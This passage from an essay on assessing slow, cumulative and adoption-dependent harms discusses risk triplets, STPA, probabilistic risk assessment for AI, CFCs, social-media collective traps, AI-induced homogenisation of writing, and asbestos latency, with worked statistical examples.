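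This is a correct way to record risks, and it also covers slow harm that begins with an accident. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of a train that carries spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. Their table lists the probability that at least a given number of people will receive at least a given dose of radiation from fallout. Any resulting cancers might take decades to appear, but the table still covers them because the dose comes from an accident. It has no entry for the tiny dose that an intact fuel container gives the people it passes on every journey.

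The reply is weaker for ordinary use because the result depends on how broadly the analyst words the scenario. The table below shows this for the invented product.

| Scenario as the analyst words it | Likelihood | Damage | Passes a screen for more than 50 victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use injures a user | 5,000 times a year | 1 injury | No |
| Normal use injures users over the course of a year | Almost certain | About 5,000 injuries | Yes, if a year of use counts as one event |
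| A faulty batch injures many users at once | Once in ten years | 60 injuries | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same injuries. Kaplan and Garrick allow either wording, since they treat every scenario as a category, such as "pipe break", which covers breaks of many sizes. Their main condition is that categories should not overlap. But the first wording produces a risk curve that stops at one injury, while the second produces one that reaches 5,000. The definition gives no reason to prefer either, and a screen for single events effectively rules out the second.

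How the analyst expresses likelihood also matters. If likelihood is the probability that the scenario happens at least once, it cannot exceed 1, and the first row looks like a single minor injury that is sure to happen. Kaplan's talk recommends using a frequency for anything that repeats, which solves the problem because the first row can be recorded as 5,000 times a year.

The broad wording also fits poorly with the two men's summary of risk as uncertainty plus damage. If the rate is known and the injuries are independent, chance will usually move the yearly total by only about 70 either way, since the typical variation in such a count is roughly its square root. An analyst might leave out such a predictable loss because it involves damage but little uncertainty.

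A more serious problem is that the procedure gives the analyst little help in finding the row. A toxicologist can define S₀ as "the animal stays healthy" because the experiment exists to look for illness. For leaded petrol, the natural plan was that drivers would buy the fuel and their engines would run without knock, and the damage happened while that plan was succeeding. An analyst could add "and nobody's health suffers" to the plan, which would make any slow harm to health a departure from it. But no broken part or failed safeguard would lead the analyst to that harm, so someone would have to think of it first.

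Kaplan and Garrick did consider scenarios that nobody has thought of. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study had said he was worried about the scenarios it had missed, and they responded by adding a final row for "other" to their list. They noted that analysts always have at least one piece of evidence for estimating its probability, which is that no such scenario has yet occurred, because otherwise it would be on the list. This reasoning is sound for explosions, which people notice. But an analyst in 1950, fifteen years before Patterson's report on lead in the air, would have been wrong to take the absence of any known disaster as evidence of safety.

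The reply works for a slow harm that someone already suspects, as long as whoever sets the screen also accepts the broad wording. It helps little with harms that nobody suspects.

### Adding up small projects

Environmental law has long dealt with this problem, because hundreds of projects that each look harmless can together ruin a river. In 1978, US regulations required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of others, since serious damage could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". This approach, called cumulative effects assessment, starts from the river and adds up what everyone does to it, whereas an ordinary assessment starts from one project and follows its effects.

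The duty to consider cumulative effects has weakened in the United States. The government deleted the definition of these effects from its regulations in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew the regulations altogether in 2025. In May of that year the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even those its approval might encourage.

New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 likewise defines effects to include cumulative ones. But *Incremental environmental change can be as hazardous as a sudden shock* (Liu, Bardsley and colleagues, 2023) reports that officials judge applications on their individual impacts and have few ways of managing the total impact. The share of Auckland's urban area that is private green space fell by about 20% between 1980 and 2016, mostly through changes on residential land. Paving over green space increases runoff and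 the risk of floods, but no single driveway makes a measurable difference, and officials have no obvious application to refuse.

Parliament was then considering a bill to replace the Act, which would have let councils adapt their rules where a "significant change" was likely. Liu and colleagues doubted that this would help with changes that are each insignificant. The bill passed later that month, and a new government repealed the resulting law in December. New Zealand's experience suggests that naming cumulative harm in a statute is not enough unless someone also has the power to limit the total and refuse a harmless-looking project that would exceed the limit.

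### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, challenged the assumption that accidents begin with a failure. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required.

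Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), therefore starts with the analysts agreeing on the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, what commands each controller can give and what information it gets back. The diagram can include managers and regulators as well as software. For every command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they look for reasons why any of these might happen.

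For leaded petrol, the diagram would have shown that the Surgeon General could recommend for or against sales, and that almost the only information he received came from medical examinations of adult men. An analyst who had listed "damage to the public's health" as a loss could have seen that he received no information about children. This is an advantage over looking for broken parts, but it depends on someone listing the loss at the start. The method also gives no estimate of the size of the loss, because Leveson deliberately does without probabilities.

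Leveson and her students report that STPA finds software and management causes that failure-based methods miss, but most of that evidence concerns accidents. Simon Mylius applied the method to advanced AI in 2025, and his case, an AI system leaking data from the company that built it, would also be an acute harm. Whether STPA is better at finding slow harms is still largely untested.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

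Probabilistic risk assessment uses event trees and fault trees to estimate how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear regulators now rely on it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for general-purpose AI systems, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors.

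They criticise existing AI assessments for assuming that harms are uncommon, obvious when they occur and fixable afterwards. Their most important change is to make assessors consider "competence-based" hazards as well as failures. These hazards arise when a system is very good at something nobody should want done. Assessors also work through a taxonomy that covers the system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it might affect, including social cohesion and collective knowledge. The taxonomy might therefore prompt an assessor to think of a slow harm to society, which a list of the system's parts would not do.

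The spreadsheet also has "propagation operators", standard descriptions of how a harm spreads or grows. One of them, accumulation, covers small harms that build up over time into a major one. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose biased medical diagnoses accumulate with widespread use until one group of patients is systematically worse off.

Three features of the procedure still favour events. Assessors must specify an initiating event for every scenario. The simpler versions of the assessment leave out the propagation operators, so a team short of time may never consider accumulation. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this so that averaging would not hide the worst danger, which makes sense for catastrophes. But slow harms add up, and the card gives ten moderate harms in a group the same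 rating as one. A separate table gives the number of scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

The likelihood scale has the limit described earlier, because its top band runs from even odds to one in ten and a harm that happens 5,000 times a year just falls in that band. The severity scale could still capture the total, because assessors may take the number of affected users into account. As with the triplet, that depends on whether they describe one injury or a year of injuries.

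Experts who reviewed the framework praised how it breaks complicated scenarios into steps. But the first user tests used an early version of the spreadsheet, and Wisakanto and colleagues report no trial of whether teams that use it find more harms of any kind.

Later in 2025, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* borrowed their idea of tracing a path from a system to a harm and applied it to six risks. Each had to fit a template of hazard, event and consequence. Biological weapons fitted easily: the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass death. For the gradual loss of human control over society, the event became "AI displaces human labour". This meets Chin's definition, taken from a risk management standard, under which an event can be any change in a set of circumstances. But the displacement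 would take years and have no clear beginning, so it is hard to see what probability an analyst could give it. For conflict between states that race to develop AI, Chin wrote that any event could be the trigger.

Chin compared gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. Chin reasonably argued that the slow spread of automated trading had made the crash possible. But in this comparison, the slow change matters only because a sudden event followed. A gradual loss that never led to a crash would have no parallel in the analysis. Chin recommends STPA for risks that arise from complex interactions, but did not carry out an STPA analysis.

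Environmental damage from data centres was the hardest risk to fit into the template. Chin entered "increasing usage of carbon intensive energy sources" as the event, then conceded that "there is no single event that triggers the harm". Chin did not try to estimate the size or likelihood of any of the six risks. The size of this one would be easier to estimate without the template, by multiplying the energy that data centres use each year by the carbon released per unit of energy and adding up the years.

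## Some harms appear only when use is widespread

Multiplying the number of users by a harm rate gives the total harm if each user causes or suffers the same harm however many other people use the product. For some products, this isn't true. One car on a road delays nobody, but ten thousand cars delay each other badly. If a researcher lent cars to 100 commuters and compared them with 100 bus passengers stuck in the same traffic, the drivers would still get to work sooner, and the study would seem to support putting more cars on the road.

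### A trial that always finds a benefit

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that a share a of a population uses a product. Each user gains b, and everyone, user or not, loses c times a squared. Average welfare is then:

W(a) = ba − ca²

Squaring keeps the loss tiny while there are few users and makes it rise steeply as more join. Harms that come from users interfering with one another grow in roughly this way, because doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs who can interfere. The table uses invented values of b = 1 and c = 2.5.

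| Share using the product | Welfare of a user | Welfare of a non-user | User minus non-user | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.975 | −0.025 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 100% | −1.5 | −2.5 (anyone who quits alone) | 1 | −1.5 |

The average is highest at 20% adoption and turns negative above 40%. Above about 63%, even users are worse off than before the product existed. But a researcher comparing users with non-users in a trial would find a gain of 1 at every level of adoption, because the loss falls equally on both groups and cancels out in the comparison. That gain is a correct estimate of what one person gets by joining while everyone else carries on as before, but it doesn't measure what happens if everyone joins.

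Measuring the whole population during a small pilot would not solve the problem. At 1% adoption, users' gains come to 0.01 per head of population and the losses to 0.00025, a fortieth as much. The researcher would rightly conclude that the pilot had done good. But if the researcher scaled that result up to everyone, they would predict an average gain of nearly 1, when the true result is a loss of 1.5. Users would not correct the mistake by giving up the product, because anyone who quit alone at full adoption would fall from −1.5 to −2.5.

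Benefits can also depend on adoption. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, so a small trial would have understated its value. The model is therefore a reason to distrust extrapolation from small trials for both harms and benefits, and the size of c for any real product has to be estimated from evidence.

### A gas that was safe in the room

Household refrigerators of the 1920s commonly used sulfur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia as the coolant. These were poisonous, some could burn, and leaks killed families in their sleep. Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had discovered the antiknock effect of tetraethyl lead, looked for a replacement that was neither flammable nor poisonous. He found dichlorodifluoromethane, the first of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which the manufacturers sold as Freon.

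The animal tests of Freon were serious by the standards of the time. Midgley's boss, Charles Kettering, recalls in his memoir *Thomas Midgley, Jr* that the testers eventually replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air with Freon without harming them. The discovery still nearly failed. Midgley's group had enough raw material for only three or four small batches, and an unsuspected impurity in all but the first quickly killed the animals. If the group had tested another batch first, they might have abandoned the compound.

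Midgley presented Freon to the American Chemical Society in 1930. He inhaled the vapour and breathed out gently over a lit candle, which went out. According to Invention & Technology, nobody in the audience could argue after that that Freon was poisonous or flammable. Kettering described it as stable and "altogether without harmful effects on man or animals", which was true for people breathing it in a kitchen.

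The stability of CFCs turned out to be the problem. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the open air, wrote that their presence there posed "no conceivable hazard" (Lawrence Hall of Science, *A Mystery Solved*). That same year the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina set out to learn what became of them. They soon worked out that the molecules would survive for 50 to 150 years on average, until very short-wave ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere broke them apart (Rowland 1987). This releases chlorine atoms, each of which can turn many ozone molecules into ordinary oxygen through a chain reaction. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

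Freon's damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount that everyone releases. One family's leaking refrigerator has no measurable effect on that family's exposure to ultraviolet light. If doctors in 1930 had given Freon refrigerators to 1,000 homes and sulfur dioxide refrigerators to another 1,000, they would have found fewer poisonings in the Freon homes. Even a perfect trial of this kind would have missed the harm to the ozone layer, however long it lasted, because both groups would have lived under the same ozone layer.

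An assessor in 1930 could have asked where the CFCs in refrigerators would go when the machines wore out, since nearly all of the gas was bound to end up in the air. But no instrument at the time could measure traces of it, and the reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone was unknown until the 1970s, so some of the forty-four-year delay between Midgley's candle demonstration and the warning about ozone was unavoidable.

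The warning was also nearly missed. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in *Nature* in 1974, and Rowland says the paper "passed almost unnoticed". In September they took five copies of a 150-page report to an American Chemical Society meeting, and the society organised a press conference. Within weeks they and others had handed out about 250 more copies. The US government proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1977 and brought it into force the next year. Governments agreed an international protocol to control emissions in September 1987. By then scientists had found that up to half of the ozone over some six million square miles of the Antarctic disappeared each October.

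### Small decisions and collective traps

Refrigerators helped thin the ozone layer, though nobody who bought one chose that result. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the American economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named this kind of outcome, which many people cause through separate choices. His original example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Fares no longer covered the cost, and the company ended the service in May 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes the dismay of commuters, who had chosen how to make each journey without ever deciding whether Ithaca should have a railway.

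However, the travellers' dismay is weak evidence that closing the railway was a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 residents each valued having a train available in a snowstorm at $20 a year, or $200,000 in total. The company could collect none of that in fares from people who stayed in their cars. If running the line cost the company less than $200,000 a year beyond its fare income, closing it made the town worse off, even though every traveller had chosen sensibly. If it cost more, closing it was right. To find out which, somebody would have had to ask residents what having the railway was worth to them.

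In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked that question about social media, using real payments. More than 1,000 students at American colleges each stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw set the price, a standard procedure that ensures nobody gains by exaggerating.

The 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these average valuations:

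| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and everyone else stays | Wants $59 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits while the other participants at the college are also paid to quit | Wants $40 | Wants $36 |
| All participants at the college quit together, the student included | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

Economists normally use an answer like the one in the top row to estimate how much a product benefits its users. By that measure, 93% of TikTok's users gain from it. But 64% of its active users would prefer that all the participating students gave it up, as would 48% of Instagram's. Students without an account were willing to pay even more than users to have all the participating students quit. Users' most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out.

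In the simple model, the loss falls on everyone, so it cancels out of the comparison. With social media, part of the loss falls only on non-users, because others exclude them or they believe they are being excluded. A trial comparing users with non-users would therefore count this harm to non-users as a benefit of using the product.

The students were valuing a mass deactivation that might never happen, since the researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a college. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of this happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that doubt did not produce the result. The researchers also ran the same procedure for map apps and found that students wanted those to exist, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies cannot explain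 the answers. A dislike of TikTok in particular could still explain part of them. The result may also be weaker for older people, since college students are unusual in having most of their friends on the same campus and the same apps.

### Stories that resemble each other

A language model may similarly improve each writer's story while pushing all the writers towards the same few ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some writers worked alone and others could ask a language model for one story idea or up to five. In 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, 600 people judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

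The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who learn that readers prefer AI-assisted stories have a reason to use AI more, and that if many writers do so, the variety of stories shrinks further.

Later work mostly supports the finding. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews two other early studies. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as an essay by GPT-4. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas produced ideas that were more similar. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares plots by ten language models with plots that people had written on a Reddit forum. Human judges rated the models' plots as more alike, and three automatic methods gave the same result.

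Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, made the dependence on adoption explicit. They define κ as the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between two pieces drawn from the same source, and compare the AI model's κ with that of people working unaided:

Δ = κ(AI) − κ(human), or zero if that is negative

A writer whose work overlaps with others' loses some of the value γ of being distinctive. If X other people use the same model, the expected loss is:

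γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

Researchers collected short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects from people and from three AI models. Δ was positive for all nine combinations of model and task, meaning that the AI outputs were more alike than the human ones. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.331, and the figures imply an average similarity of about 0.93 between two of its slogans, against 0.60 between two human ones. A user's expected loss ranged from 12% to 28% of the value of being distinctive with one other user, and from 73% to 96% with ten.

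The estimated loss at ten users is probably too high. The formula treats Δ as the chance that two people's work will clash, but a similarity score of 0.93 between two slogans does not mean they have a 93% chance of clashing. For the object task, Azad and Baten also measured how often two answers named the same use, which is closer to a real clash. On that measure the models still repeated themselves more than people did, but the gap was much smaller. Their test also covers only what the models write, which people usually change.

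*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two preregistered trials, with 200 and 400 participants, that tested how much people change AI-generated text. Participants wrote a short story or a product pitch, half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers offered half of each group a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. The AI's first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". Participants made the texts much more varied before submitting them, but the AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests of meaning and style.

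Rewarding originality increased variety on six of seven measures among AI users who wrote pitches. In the smaller story trial, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Paying for originality never made the AI users' work as varied as that of people writing alone. Participants with more experience of AI copied more of its text, so practice may not solve the problem.

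No published study appears to have failed outright to reproduce Doshi and Hauser's result, but studies disagree about how large the effect is and whether it can be fixed. Azad and Baten found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased variety in all nine combinations, and that giving the model a mixture of personalities helped in eight. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that raising the temperature, or telling the model what to avoid, did little. Both could be right if randomness changes the wording more than the plot. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which the human contributes.

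None of these experiments shows harm. A reader loses nothing when a story resembles another she never sees. Any harm would come from a whole culture drawing on fewer ideas, and similarity scores for a few hundred short texts are only a first step towards measuring that.

### Whether AI narrows science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. The researchers also placed each paper in a mathematical space according to its content, and found that random batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of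 non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think the cause is that AI draws scientists to topics that already have plenty of data.

Hao and colleagues conclude that adopting AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their evidence does not establish this. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI to science without it. A narrow group of AI papers makes the literature narrower only if scientists write them in place of more varied ones. The rewards for individual scientists make this substitution plausible, but the 4.63% figure does not measure it. Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully identify cause and effect, and most of their evidence predates modern language models.

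*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how the scientists use it. This is compatible with the less encouraging result from Hao and colleagues, since each paper can be unusual by the standards of earlier work and still resemble the other new ones, as happened with the short stories.

Researchers also worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many people make decisions with the same system. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm can end up with worse recruits overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. It is unclear whether AI systems that do research by themselves will be as uniform. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested systems that carry out whole empirical studies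 and found that they used diverse methods.

### Knowledge comes late and control comes early

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies face a dilemma with every new technology. Early on, they can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and resist change. The dilemma is severe when harm depends on adoption, as the invented product shows. At 1% adoption, the harm to each person is 0.00025, which no survey would detect. At 60%, it is 0.9, but by then most people use the product and would lose by giving it up alone.

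*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an American law review article, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, because the pollutant's chemistry is the same whatever emits it. They have also done well with reactors and airliners, which a few competent organisations run with layers of safety equipment. They have struggled with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with broad technologies that are hard to define. CFCs caused harm in a newly discovered way, but only a few companies made them, so they could be controlled once the chemistry was clear. A loss of variety in writing should be among the harder cases, because it would depend on how people respond to AI, which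 has very broad uses.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can later change or abandon cheaply. This is sensible, but it leaves open when to change course.

### Trials of whole communities and staged release

Randomising whole communities instead of individuals produces better evidence. Suppose researchers gave the invented product to nobody in some towns, 30% of people in others and 60% in the rest. If each town bore only the harm from its own users, average welfare would be 0, 0.075 and −0.3, so the change from a gain to a loss would be obvious. Comparing non-users in the 60% towns with people in the towns without the product would show a loss of 0.9, which an ordinary trial subtracts away.

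*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. The researchers randomly varied the share of job seekers who got help across 235 local areas. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of other job seekers in the same area, and the gains did not last. A trial that only compared job seekers with and without help in the same area would have counted the jobs that others missed out on as part of the scheme's success.

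Such trials are expensive because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less independent evidence. If a trial covers 20 towns with 1,000 people each, and the correlation between people in the same town is 0.02, statisticians divide the sample by 1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.02, or about 21. The 20,000 people then give about as much information as 950 unrelated ones. These trials also work only if the harm stays within the town. Comparing the ozone above towns with and without CFCs would not have revealed the damage, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere. A trial of AI writing tools in one town would miss any effect on what the whole country reads.

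Staged release means offering a product to a few groups at a time and checking for harm before going further. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, for commercial reasons. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This was useful evidence about what happens when a whole community adopts a product, but it came eighteen years after the rollout began, when much of the world was on social media. A staged release protects people only if someone measures the effects during each stage and can stop the next one. A company that stops may also lose customers to a rival that continues.

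How the first users are spread out affects how soon a local harm is noticed. If a company gives the invented product to 5% of people in every town, each person loses 0.00625 and nobody will notice. If it gives the product to everyone in 5% of the towns, it reaches just as many people, but average welfare in those towns falls to −1.5. This makes the harm visible early but concentrates it on a few towns, whose residents would have to agree to the arrangement.

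When a harm is global from the start, no arrangement of early users would help detect it. The only early evidence is about how the harm would come about, and researchers can sometimes get it before the damage is large, as Molina and Rowland did for CFCs. Azad and Baten's comparison of AI output with human work is a similar attempt, since a developer can run it before anyone uses the model. But it needs a sample of unaided human work, which may become harder to collect as more people write with AI.

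## Slow build-up and weak statistical signals

A staged release gives a useful warning only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. Some harms take decades to build up, so any pilot ends long before they show. Others start at once but raise the rate of a common illness so little that the first users look no different from anyone else.

### A stock that fills slowly

Suppose that a factory releases an amount E of a pollutant into a lake every year, and that the pollutant breaks down or washes out at a rate k. The stock S in the lake then changes as follows:

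dS/dt = E − kS

The stock rises until the loss kS equals E, so its final level is E/k. If the lake starts clean, the stock after t years is:

S(t) = (E/k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

The table compares a persistent pollutant, which loses about 2% a year, with one that has a half-life of about four months.

| Years since releases began | Share of final level, k = 0.02 | Share of final level, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
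| 1 | 2% | 86% |
| 5 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 18% | Over 99% |
| 35 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 86% | Over 99% |

If harm is proportional to the stock, a one-year study would capture most of the eventual harm from the short-lived pollutant but only a fiftieth of that from the persistent one. If harm begins only above a threshold of, say, 40% of the final level, the persistent pollutant would cause no harm for the first 25 years.

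The stock also falls slowly once releases end, halving every ln 2 / k years, or about every 35 years for the persistent pollutant. A partial cut in releases may not lower the stock at all. After 20 years the stock has reached 33% of its final level. If the factory then halves its releases, the stock keeps rising, because its new final level is 50% of the old one.

CFCs behave roughly like this. A molecule that survives for 50 years on average has a k of 0.02, and some CFCs last longer. The scientists who assess the ozone layer for the United Nations expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, despite the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

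Nobody can observe in the first year how much of a chemical will eventually build up in the environment, but chemists can often estimate how quickly it breaks down, as Rowland and Molina did for CFCs. European chemicals law uses this kind of evidence. Regulators can list a substance as being of very high concern because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, without proof that it has hurt anyone. The rule will cover some harmless substances, but it is one of the few that work before a slow harm has appeared.

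### Asbestos and the forty-year wait

Asbestos fibres lodge in the lungs and build up with each year of dusty work, and the diseases they cause take years or decades more to appear. Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, warned about the dust in 1898. Gee and Greenberg quote her remark that the only convincing proof would be reliable comparative statistics of deaths or health, which were "practically unattainable" for any one factory. She added that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

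Gee heard the same argument in the 1980s, when he visited British asbestos plants as a trade union adviser. Workers told him about pensioners who had spent decades in the factory and were still fit enough to come to the annual party. Those who had died of asbestos disease were absent, so nobody at the party thought about them.

Statistics on the harm from asbestos could have been collected earlier than they were. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, and added that factories were now said to take much more trouble over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. In 1930 the inspectors Merewether and Price reported on a survey of 363 asbestos workers. They found scarred lungs in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the trade and in none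 of those with less than four, so a survey of only recent recruits would have found no scarring. These figures were probably too low, since the survey left out anyone who had already quit through illness.

Historians disagree about whether officials should have acted sooner. Peter Bartrip argued in *Too little too late* that there was no compelling medical evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s and that the charge of delay rests on hindsight. He is probably right that Deane's few sentences were not enough to justify regulation. They were still reason enough to count deaths, and the evidence stayed weak partly because nobody did. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers had stopped covering asbestos workers. *Protecting the workers*, another history of the industry, concludes that government, industry and doctors had plenty of warning, even allowing for how slowly the diseases developed.

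Gee and Greenberg describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to cause lung cancer, and by then the factory is usually cleaner. The company can therefore blame the cancers on old conditions and say that current conditions are safe, which nobody can test for another 20 years or more. Murray's remark in 1906 was an early version of this argument. In 1964, researchers who had studied one regulated factory in Rochdale told a New York conference that the danger there had possibly gone altogether.

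Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears about 40 years after exposure on average, and a few months of exposure seem to be enough to cause it. One British surgeon died of it at 47 after breathing asbestos dust in tunnels under a London hospital where he trained between 1966 and 1973. British asbestos imports peaked 50 to 60 years before the forecast peak in mesothelioma deaths. The deaths levelled off at about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, more than a decade after Britain banned asbestos. A Dutch estimate suggests that a ban in 1965, when most experts had accepted the link, would have saved about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030.

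### What each generation takes as normal

Slow change is also hard to notice because the people watching it are replaced. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation then takes the depleted stocks as normal. He thought his colleagues should use old anecdotes as data, and gave the example of a Danish fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had become very rare in those waters.

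Suppose a stock shrinks by 2% a year and a career lasts 30 years. Each scientist sees a loss of about 45% over a career, but after three careers the stock has shrunk by 84%.

Pauly offered little evidence that people forget. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and some of them had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. People may remember the past as better than it was, but only a very large exaggeration would explain the difference.

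Measurements can also miss a slow change if they begin after it is under way. In 1965, Clair Patterson corrected researchers who had taken the lead level of an already polluted world as natural. Scientists can avoid this error by recording a baseline before a technology spreads, or by finding an old one, as they now do with air trapped in polar ice.

### Five cases and ten cases

The size of a harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate. But whether anyone could detect it depends largely on the background rate and the relative risk (the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among others).

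Two hypothetical products each have 10,000 users. The first makes users 50 times as likely to get a disease that normally strikes 1 person in 100,000 a year. The second makes users 10% more likely to get a disease that normally strikes 1 person in 100 a year.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Relative risk | 50 | 1.1 |
| Cases expected without the product | 0.1 | 100 |
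| Cases with the product | 5 | 110 |
| Extra cases | 4.9 | 10 |
| Probability of at least that many cases by chance | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 6 |

The second product harms twice as many people, but chance alone typically changes the number of cases in a group of that size by about 10, so an investigator who saw 110 cases would have no reason to suspect anything.

The rare disease stands out because doctors know how rare it is in the whole population. An investigator who had only a control group of 10,000 would probably find no cases in it, and five cases against none just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Registries of rare diseases are therefore very useful even without a trial.

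For the common disease, the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that the study will report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With rates of 1% and 1.1%:

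n = 7.85 × 0.02078 / 0.000001 ≈ 163,000

To detect a 10% increase in risk, the study needs about 163,000 users and as many non-users. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in rates, so if the increase is only 5%, the study needs about 637,000 people in each group.

Asbestos causes both mesothelioma and lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg describe how a doctor and a pathologist in South Africa traced mesothelioma to asbestos from 47 cases, 45 of whom had been exposed to it. In 1955, Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, but the British government took another 30 years to accept the link as grounds for compensation. Smoking had by then made lung cancer so common that it was much harder to tell which cases asbestos had caused. Germany had begun compensating workers for asbestos-related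 lung cancer in 1943, when lung cancer was far less common.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

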